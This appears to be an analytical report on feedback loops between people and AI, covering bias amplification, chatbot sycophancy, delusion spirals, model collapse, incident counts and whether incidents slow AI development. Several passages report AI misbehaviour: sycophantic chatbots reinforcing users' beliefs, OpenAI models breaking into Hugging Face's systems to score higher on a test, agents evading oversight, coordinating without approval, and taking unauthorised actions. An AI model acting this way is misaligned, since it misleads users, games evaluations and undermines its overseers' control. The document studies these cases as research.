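The loops between people and models are the easiest AI feedback loops to study by experiment, because researchers can randomly choose which chatbot a person talks to, which posts they see, or which texts a model learns from. They can't randomly assign chip supplies to countries. Experiments have covered the full loop, on a small scale, for conversation and training data, but only parts of it for recommendation systems, which choose what people see on social media.

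### A bias that passes through a neural network

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces in each set were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1 percent of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65.3 percent of new sets as more sad.

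Another 50 people then did the task, first alone and later with the network, whose answer they saw after giving their own. They answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time alone and 56.3 percent with the network, rising to 61.4 percent in the last of six blocks. These figures count only their first answer to each set, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying. The share did not rise significantly in a version where people replaced the network.

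If we measure bias as the distance from 50 percent, 3.1 points of bias went into the network, 15.3 came out, and the new group's bias rose by 6.4 points on average. One trip around the loop therefore returned about twice the original bias, which suggests a gain of about 2, though the 95 percent range for the original bias is about 1 to 6 points. That uncertainty alone means the gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 6.

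The network's fivefold amplification also depended on noisy data. People classified only 63 percent of the sets correctly, so the network could often predict their answers better by favouring the more common answer. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with 3 percent switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 percent. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If people picked up the same fraction of the network's bias whichever labels it was trained on, then with nearly correct labels, less than half of the original bias would remain after one pass from people to the network and back.

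Glickman and Sharot stopped after one trip around the loop and didn't train a second network on the answers of the people whom the first had biased. A gain of 2 could not last, because a bias can't grow past 50 points. People working alone lost most of their bias after the first block, so a pause between trips might weaken the loop.

Their other experiments measured only AI's effect on people, which varied a lot. An algorithm that overestimated the share of dots moving to the right by 25 points raised people's bias by only about 2 points. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. In a third experiment, participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. After they saw pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed white men, the share choosing a white man rose from 32 to 38 percent, but it did not rise in a control group.

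### Conversations with an agreeable chatbot

Chatbots can also adapt to each user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them. If a model agrees with a mistaken user, the user may become more confident and make a stronger claim, which the model then agrees with too. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány and colleagues (2026) call this "bidirectional belief amplification" and argue that it can reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people.

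Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether this amplification happens in ordinary decisions. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one that was instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

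The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62 percent of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller after a chat than without one. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the gap to grow.

This comparison covers the whole loop, because the chatbot responded to the user's leaning and the user then responded to the chatbot. If the gap would have been 1 standard deviation without a chat, the conversation reduced it to 0.78, so the amplification factor was below 1. On average, these conversations acted as a balancing loop, probably because even slanted advice contains facts and counterarguments. People's choices converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments. The more sycophantic chatbot produced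 less convergence, so agreement pushes in the reinforcing direction. Even with that chatbot, though, people with opposite leanings didn't end up significantly further apart than people who had decided alone.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users' confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale after an average of 3.4 exchanges with an AI, but sycophancy may not be the reason. The rise did not differ significantly between four versions of the AI, which ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic. Talking something through may make people more confident regardless of what the other side says.

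The problem may be worse in personal conflicts, since a model knows only what the user has told it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Those with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship than those with a non-sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison doesn't show how either group differs from people who use no AI. They also cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), which used a rule-guessing puzzle, as evidence that AI may make people more likely to look only for examples that fit their guess.

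A slower loop runs through developers, who train models partly on users' ratings. If users rate flattering answers highly, each round of training may make the model more flattering. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

The evidence on what users want is mixed. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants discussed personal dilemmas with AI over several weeks, and most chose a sycophantic version when given the choice. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that their participants considered the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyable. They also sent standard messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy. Either this loop is weak or developers are counteracting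 it.

### When conversations go badly wrong

Researchers can learn little from three-minute chats about the very long conversations in which some users develop delusions, and deliberately causing such episodes would be unethical. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) instead analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had been through such an episode. They used a language model to label the messages that endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much these messages, whether from the user or the chatbot, raised the odds of later ones.

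| Earlier messages from | Next message from | Average increase in the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Chatbot | About 200% |
| User | User | About 48% |
| Chatbot | User | About 46% |
| User | Chatbot | About 27% |

A user's message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages was the largest and most persistent. This suggests that getting a chatbot to retract an earlier error, or starting a new conversation, might help more than making it less agreeable.

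Influence ran in both directions, but the figures don't give a gain, because the same percentage increase in odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. For example, an increase that raises a 15 percent chance to 21 percent raises a 50 percent chance to 59 percent. Like Granger's test, the method can also make a shared cause, such as a video the user had watched, look like influence. Many of the 19 people came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the estimates describe cases where something had already gone wrong.

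### Predictions that change what people do

A recommendation system predicts which posts someone will click on, shows them those posts, and learns from the clicks. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi et al., 2025) describes this as a potentially endless loop. The predictions are partly self-fulfilling because people can only click on posts they see.

Researchers use the term performative prediction for a forecast that changes what it forecasts. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. If sellers trust a high forecast, they may ask for more, and the next version of the algorithm is then trained on the higher prices. High accuracy doesn't rule out this feedback loop, because a forecast that pushed prices up to the predicted level would also appear accurate.

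*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when repeated retraining settles down. In simplified form, the condition depends on a loop gain, which is how much outcomes respond to forecasts multiplied by how much the retrained model responds to outcomes. Retraining is guaranteed to settle only if the loop gain stays below 1. If a 1 percent higher forecast raises sale prices by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent rise in prices raises the next forecast by 0.8 percent, the loop gain is 0.4 and forecasts settle.

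### What experiments on feeds can measure

The best-known experiments on social media feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmically ranked one for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes didn't change measurably. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, a study of 23,377 people, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much content users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on polarisation.

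Newer experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in 1,256 people's feeds. Over ten days, this changed how warmly people felt about the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

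Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on made people's views on several issues more conservative, but switching it off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. In this small feedback loop, what a person saw in their feed changed what they would see later. The Facebook experiments switched an algorithm off, so they might have missed effects that had already built up.

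All of these experiments changed the feeds of a small fraction of users, so they mainly measured how a feed affects the person reading it. Suppose 20,000 of a platform's 200 million users get a new feed. If they click as often as everyone else, they supply 0.01 percent of the data that the ranking system learns from, so the system hardly changes. Their friends post what they would have posted anyway, and publishers still write for the old algorithm.

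If the platform changed everyone's feed, the ranking system, friends and publishers would all respond. Suppose a new feed directly raises clicks on hostile posts by 1 percentage point, and each extra point across the platform leads to enough new hostile posts to add another 0.6. Changing everyone's feed would then raise these clicks by 2.5 points in total, but an experiment on a few users would show a rise of 1 point whether or not the platform-wide loop existed.

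To measure that loop, a platform would have to choose communities with few links between them, assign whole communities to different feeds, and train a separate ranking system on each community's clicks. Outsiders can't do this without the platform's cooperation. They could compare communities that already differ, but the reflection problem would make it hard to separate people's influence on each other from what they have in common.

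### Models that learn from models

Model-written text is easier to experiment with, because researchers can train one model on another's output and repeat the process. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later version on text from the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and the text gradually degenerated. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10 percent of the original data reduced the damage to a minor loss of quality.

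Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers don't usually throw away old data. They compared replacing the training data in each generation with adding new model-written data to everything collected before. In a simple statistical model, each generation adds some random error. If each generation learns only from the one before, it inherits all earlier errors, a gain of exactly 1, so the expected squared error after ten generations is ten times that of the first.

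If the data accumulate, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so the new error in that generation counts for 1/n as much. Squaring these contributions and adding them gives

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds about 1.64. Experiments with small language models and image generators agreed with this pattern, with replacement degrading the models and accumulation preventing collapse.

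The loop ran for many full cycles in these experiments, which makes it the best measured of the three in the laboratory. Real developers work differently, in ways that could help or hurt, because they filter their data and often use model-written text on purpose. Kolt and colleagues note that such text was central to developing reasoning models like DeepSeek's R1. If a program can check a model's answers to mathematical problems, training on the correct ones can remove errors as well as pass them on.

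For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center ran an AI detector on a random sample of 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent. Among .com pages, the share was 9.4 percent in January 2026, up from about 1 percent in January 2021. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so the earlier figure roughly indicates how often the detector mistakes human text for AI text. On .edu and .gov pages, the share was still about 1 percent.

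Estimates for new pages are much higher. Pew found signs of AI authorship on 35 percent of pages published since ChatGPT's release, but it warns that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date and that these aren't a random subset. A study by Dolezal and colleagues, described in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), also arrived at about 35 percent for new websites in mid-2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the company Graphite estimated that about half of new articles are mainly AI-written, with little change since early 2025.

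For training, the 10 percent figure may matter more than the 35 or 50 percent, because developers can keep using old pages. But none of these figures measures the share of model-written text in any company's training data, which depends on what the company collects and filters out. The surveys also don't measure how many errors pass from one model to the next. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI texts were 33 percent more similar to each other than human texts were, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Collapse would first appear as a loss of variety, but a few popular models writing in much the same way could just as well cause that loss.

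### A threshold for people and AI together

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, put people, sharing and training data into one model. It tracks the average error in what people believe and the error in what AI produces. People get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from each other. Sharing between people multiplies errors by α, checking and forgetting remove a fraction δ of them, and filters remove a fraction κ of AI's errors before they reach anyone. Each new AI model carries over its predecessor's error with weight γ and learns from current beliefs with weight 1 − γ. Errors die out if

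α(1 − δ)(1 − μ) + (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ) < 1.

The first term is the part of an error that returns through other people, and the second is the part that returns through AI. With α = 1.2, δ = 0.2, μ = 0.3 and no filters, the terms are 0.67 and 0.24. Their sum is 0.91, which is below 1, so errors fade.

The weight on the past, γ, doesn't appear in the condition because it affects how quickly AI catches up with a change in people's beliefs, not whether it eventually does. This is compatible with the finding that keeping old data prevents collapse, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues keep the original human data in the training set permanently, while the influence of such data fades with every generation in Bos and Bosi's model.

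Bos and Bosi conclude that society needs stronger filters as it relies more on AI, but their formula doesn't support this. In the range where they find this result, the required filtering is below zero, so no filter is needed. Without filters, the sum is a weighted average of α(1 − δ) and 1 − δ, and the second is always below 1. The sum can therefore exceed 1 only if errors would already grow among people who used no AI. In that case, relying more on AI lowers the sum. With α = 1.4 and δ = 0.2, the sum is 1.12 without AI and 0.96 when people get half of their information from it. AI could still push a stable society over the threshold by discouraging people from checking facts, an effect Bos and Bosi include in an extension.

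Their main analysis doesn't estimate any of the parameters. The surveys of AI-written pages come closest to measuring μ, but μ is the share of what people take in that comes from AI, and many web pages have hardly any readers. Feed experiments measure how a feed affects its reader, which is only one component of α. To estimate δ and κ, researchers would have to follow particular errors through a population and count how many people drop them and how many AI errors the filters catch.

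The model also leaves out how much AI amplifies the errors it learns from, which may matter more. Its AI only averages those errors, whereas Glickman and Sharot's network enlarged them fivefold when the labels were noisy. If AI multiplied errors by h as it learned them, the second term would be h times as large. In the example with a sum of 0.91, errors would start to grow once h passed about 1.4. Researchers could measure h by training AI models on text that contains an error at a known rate and counting how often the models repeat it.

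## Do incidents and public concern slow AI development?

Most of the loops covered so far speed up AI development. The main loop that should slow it down has four links: faster development causes more incidents, incidents make people worried, worried people demand rules or restraint, and restraint slows development. The Longterm Wiki's figure of 0.30 for this loop isn't based on any measurement, but there is some evidence on each link, and it suggests the last link has been very weak so far.

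### Counting incidents

Of the two best-known public records of AI incidents, one is about six times the size of the other. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD monitor also lists 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

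Volunteers submit material, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so the trend in recorded incidents could change if a few of them lost interest. The OECD monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news stories. It processes articles in four-day windows, so an accident can appear again when a lawsuit or follow-up story comes out later.

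Both records depend on the press. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AI Incident Database includes only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media, and almost all of those come from English-language reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that AI incident databases overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases in incident reporting. When the public pays more attention to AI, people report more incidents, even if nothing else has changed. As AI becomes routine, its failures stop being news and people report fewer. The first bias is a particular problem for measuring this loop, because incidents raise concern, but concern also raises the number of recorded incidents.

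Mengesha and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when American users sought support:

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Separate individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
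| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share of conversations with a bad response | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

Harm rose more slowly than use, so the average conversation became safer. Estimating the first link from the OECD entries would suggest that 1 percent more use leads to about 2.1 percent more incidents. Estimating it from the number of bad responses, which is itself an estimate, would suggest that 1 percent more use leads to 0.5 percent more bad responses.

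The last two rows are also uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues took the rate of bad responses from OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT on difficult conversations and applied it to every chatbot, so the fall from 60 to 33 percent depends entirely on those tests. The researchers estimate only a 59 percent probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell. But if the fall is real, it suggests that companies can respond to harm by making their products safer without slowing AI development.

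### OpenAI's 19 cases

Changes in disclosure can themselves create a trend in reported incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then set up a public page for cases of misbehaving agents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under a new disclosure framework, which OpenAI published in mid-September. A month later the page listed 19 cases.

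Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of the 19 incidents took place in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. A count by publication date therefore shows misbehaviour surging in the autumn, while a count by event date shows it peaking in early summer and then falling.

Neither trend is reliable. Recent months may look better only because OpenAI hasn't found their incidents yet. All four cases that it added in mid-October took place in June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. In the meantime, OpenAI also blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, which should prevent some incidents, and monitored much more of their activity, which should uncover others.

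The number of reported incidents also depends on how an incident is defined. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* lists unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems among the behaviours the framework covers. A company that disclosed only successful break-ins would report fewer incidents with the same models.

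Outsiders may not learn much from new reporting laws. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only very serious events at a handful of leading developers. Neither requires public disclosure. The EU's AI Act covers more companies, but the authorities that receive the reports have no duty to combine or publish them.

### Concern, and why it can fall when rules arrive

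To measure how incidents affect concern, pollsters have to ask the same question repeatedly. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022, 52 percent in 2023 and 50 percent in 2025. The jump came in the months after ChatGPT's release, when many people first used a chatbot. Concern then levelled off, although news reports of incidents kept increasing. These polls are therefore only weak evidence that ordinary incidents change public opinion much.

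Concern is also different from demand for rules. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed a thermostatic model of opinion, in which

demand for more regulation = preferred level − actual level.

Suppose people want regulation at 60 on a scale of 100 and the actual level is 20, so demand for more regulation is 40. A bad accident raises the preferred level to 80 and demand to 60. In response, legislators pass a law that raises the actual level to 50. Demand falls to 30, which is lower than before the accident, even though people now want stricter rules. A pollster who asked only whether the government should do more might conclude that the public had lost interest.

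Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence spending, where support for further increases fell after spending rose. If the model also holds for AI, each new rule weakens the pressure for the next. Because people respond to the rules they notice, a law that sounds strict but hardly affects training could reduce demand for further rules as much as a law that does slow training. American federal legislation on AI has largely stalled, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, so this effect has had little chance to occur at the federal level so far.

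The people who build AI may matter more than the public in the short run, because they can stop a training run without waiting for a law. Two commentaries suggest that the Hugging Face hack made them more worried. *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes many people growing far more alarmed as details came out, and *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* calls the hack the key incident behind a shift from optimism. Both accounts are impressions, and the people who worry most visibly online may not be typical of AI companies' staff.

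### Which responses followed an incident?

| Response | Date | Did an incident prompt it? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York pass reporting laws | September and December 2025 | Not the incidents of 2026, which came later |
| OpenAI pauses model training | July 2026 | Yes, the Hugging Face hack |
| AI companies' staff ask for tools to slow development | July 2026 | Partly, by one account |
| Anthropic pauses some training and moves engineers to security | By 1 September 2026 | Yes, unauthorised actions by Claude |
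| Voters restrict data centres | 3 November 2026 | No, mainly local costs |
| Anthropic delays its next training run | November 2026 to January 2027 | No, according to its chief executive |

The clearest responses came from the companies where the incidents happened. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the hack forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that they had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs.

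The reason for the staff letter is less clear. Fortune (2026) attributes it to the wave of incidents, but the letter itself, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), gives a different reason: companies may be close to automating AI research, and progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. Some of its 1,386 signatories may have held that view for years and signed because the incidents made it easier to say in public.

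By CNBC's count, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November, and they sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Their votes could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, though developers may build in other towns instead. This is a separate balancing loop, because it starts from data centre construction rather than AI incidents.

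Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one was the reason (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so we shouldn't count the delay as a direct response to an incident. The summer's incidents may still have made the company more cautious in general, but we can't tell from the dates alone whether it would have delayed training without them.

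One government response was quick. In June, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). A sales ban reduces revenue, but it doesn't stop a company from using its own models for research, so it may have little effect on the AI research loop.

### How far a delay slows AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a simulation of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days. The main assumption is that research continues while pretraining is delayed. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

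A six-week delay to a new AI model can set research back by only a few days. Suppose the only loss is that researchers use the old model for those 42 days. If the new model would have made their research 6 percent faster, they lose about 2.5 days of progress. If it would have made their research 30 percent faster, they lose about 10 days. Researchers can make up some of the loss by running experiments on the chips that would have trained the new model.

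Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. This waiting period lengthens every cycle of the research loop, while the pretraining delay happens only once.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
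| 14-day wait for every new model | AI automates all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI automates all AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The estimate for the longer wait uses the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Lifland stresses that all of these estimates are medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. They used the same model, so their similar results aren't independent confirmation. They say the effect is modest because researchers carry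 on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

Restricting research itself has a larger estimated effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's computing power. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting this limit in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

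A weak last link makes the whole loop weak. Suppose AI development speeds up enough that dangerous capabilities will arrive 100 days earlier. Incidents rise, people worry, and companies respond by delaying training runs by 100 days in total. If each day of delay slows progress as little as the AI Futures Project estimates, the delays recover about 6 of the 100 days, so the loop's gain is −0.06.

| Response to a 100-day speed-up | Loop gain | Change that remains |
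|---|---|---|
| Companies delay training runs by 100 days in total | −0.06 | 94 days earlier |
| Concern is twice as effective, and they delay by 200 days | −0.12 | 89 days earlier |
| They instead wait 30 days before using each new model for research | About −0.65 | 61 days earlier |

Doubling the effect of concern hardly matters when the restraint it produces hardly slows AI. The choice of restraint matters far more. (The last row assumes that a 30-day wait would delay AI by about 65 days, between Gould and Bostock's results for 14 and 60 days.)

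Delays within the loop weaken it further. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases took months to reach the public, and New York's law takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it.

### Do rivals slow down too?

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the estimate of 2–3 days, because six weeks can be half of a company's lead and still barely change when the most dangerous AI arrives. A company that delays in this way therefore loses a lot of ground to competitors for each day by which it slows AI.

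How much a delay slows the industry also depends on rivals. Suppose the leading company delays a model by six weeks and its closest rival is three weeks behind. The rival then reaches the same level three weeks after the leader would have, so the best available AI is set back by three weeks instead of six, or by less if the rival speeds up to take advantage.

So far, Anthropic's rivals have clearly supported slowing down, but there is less evidence that they have done it. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh. Nvidia's chief executive had argued against slowing two days earlier. Fortune describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to show more concern for safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers. Anthropic announced its training delay too recently for rivals'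 releases to reflect any reaction.

Restraint could spread between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. Amodei considers this effect very strong but gives no figures. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Both mechanisms would give one company's restraint a larger effect than the previous calculation suggests.

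### One severe event

The average effect of many small incidents is a poor guide to the effect of a large one. Suppose that 99 incidents have no effect on the pace of AI development and the hundredth delays it by a year. The average delay is then 3.65 days per incident, but anyone who studied only the first 99 would estimate it as zero.

*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) recommends lobbying the US federal government for a pause, or for much slower development, if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face hack occurs within six months. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel gave a 19 percent chance that deliberate restraint will delay by at least a year the arrival of AI able to do nearly all white-collar work. That estimate is a judgement, but it is hard to reconcile with a loop that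 can never recover more than a few days.

Regulators' response to incidents can change abruptly, as it did in aviation. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, regulators let the other planes of that type keep flying. A second one crashed in March 2019 and killed 157. Regulators around the world grounded the type within days, and the United States kept it grounded for 20 months. The second crash killed fewer people than the first, but the two together suggested a design fault. An estimate of the regulatory response based only on the first crash would have missed almost all of it.

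The closest thing to a measurement of this effect comes from the nuclear industry. The economist Zsuzsanna Csereklyei compared reactor construction in 31 countries between 1965 and 2009. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States did not reduce construction starts worldwide, but the far worse Chernobyl accident in 1986 did. In some regions, the effect wore off after ten to thirty years.

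Even for Three Mile Island, a simple comparison of the years before and after the accident would mislead, because the decline in reactor orders that is often blamed on it had mostly happened already. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only 2 in 1978, the year before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

Countries can react very differently to the same event. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and set a date for closing the rest. China stopped approving new plants for about a year and a half, then resumed. If governments reacted as differently to a severe AI accident, its effect on worldwide progress would depend heavily on whether the leading developers were in the countries that stopped AI development.

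## How uncertain is an amplification factor?

Every estimate of a loop's gain has some error, and because the amplification factor is 1 / (1 − gain), a symmetric error in the gain produces a lopsided error in the factor. Suppose a gain is estimated at 0.6, with normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 0.15. The central amplification factor is 2.5. About two-thirds of the probability lies between gains of 0.45 and 0.75, which give factors of 1.8 and 4.0. The 95 percent range runs from about 0.31 to 0.89, which gives factors from 1.4 to 9.4. The true factor might therefore be about 1 below the central estimate or almost 7 above it.

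The imbalance comes from dividing by a number that may be close to zero. An error of 0.01 in the gain changes the factor by only 0.02 when the gain is 0.31, but by nearly 1 when the gain is 0.89. This is mostly not a problem for weak loops. With a gain of 0.2 and the same standard deviation, the 95 percent range for the factor is only 0.9 to 2.0.

### Why not report the average?

In this example, there is a 0.4 percent chance that the gain is above 1, where the formula doesn't apply. The average amplification factor is infinite even if an analyst leaves those cases out. Gains between 0.99 and 0.999 add about 0.18 to the average, gains between 0.999 and 0.9999 add about another 0.18, and so on forever, because each band is a tenth as likely as the one before but has factors ten times as large.

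A simulation still produces an average because it makes a finite number of draws, but that average depends heavily on the draw closest to 1. In a run of 10,000 draws, a single gain of 0.9999 raises the average by 1.

The median does not have this problem. Half of the possible gains are above 0.6, so half of the amplification factors are above 2.5, if we treat the factor as unlimited for gains of 1 or more. Other quantiles work the same way.

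Another option is to estimate the total change after a fixed number of trips round the loop. After four trips, the 95 percent range in the example is 1.4 to 4.0, and even a gain of 1.2 gives a total of only 7.4. These totals have a meaningful average, and they are also more useful for many decisions because no loop is likely to keep the same gain forever.

### What climate scientists learned

Climate scientists have struggled with the same formula for decades. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Without feedback it would be about 1.2°C, but warming also adds water vapour, melts ice and changes clouds, which leads to more warming. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, write the total as 1.2 / (1 − f), where f is the loop gain. A gain of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, typical of climate models at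 the time, gives a central estimate of 3.4°C and a 95 percent range of about 2 to 12.6°C. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, papers from the 1980s had shown essentially the same thing.

Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of individual feedbacks would hardly narrow the range of possible warming. Hannart (2009) replied that on their own assumptions, reducing the spread of feedback estimates reduces uncertainty about warming almost in proportion. Both have a point, because they look at different parts of the distribution. If the gain is centred on 0.65, halving its standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8°C at about 18 percent but cuts the chance of more than 8°C from 16 to 2 percent. Better measurements of AI loops could similarly leave the probability of moderately fast scenarios almost unchanged while ruling out most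 of the extreme ones.

A second objection is that the long tail depends on a linear model, in which the gain stays the same however large the change becomes. Suppose instead that the feedback weakens as the change grows, so that a push of 1 leads to a total x, where

x = 1 + gain × x − 0.02x².

In the opening example, the central factor then falls only from 2.5 to 2.2, but the top of the 95 percent range falls from 9.4 to 4.9. A gain of exactly 1 gives a factor of 7.1 instead of infinity. Roe and Baker tested this for two climate feedbacks and found that the nonlinear terms had the same effect as lowering the gain by 0.01 or 0.02. Removing the skew completely would take changes about 25 times as large. The objection is stronger for AI, where a shortage of chips or a stage of research that AI can't improve could weaken the loop much more than the nonlinear terms weaken those climate feedbacks.

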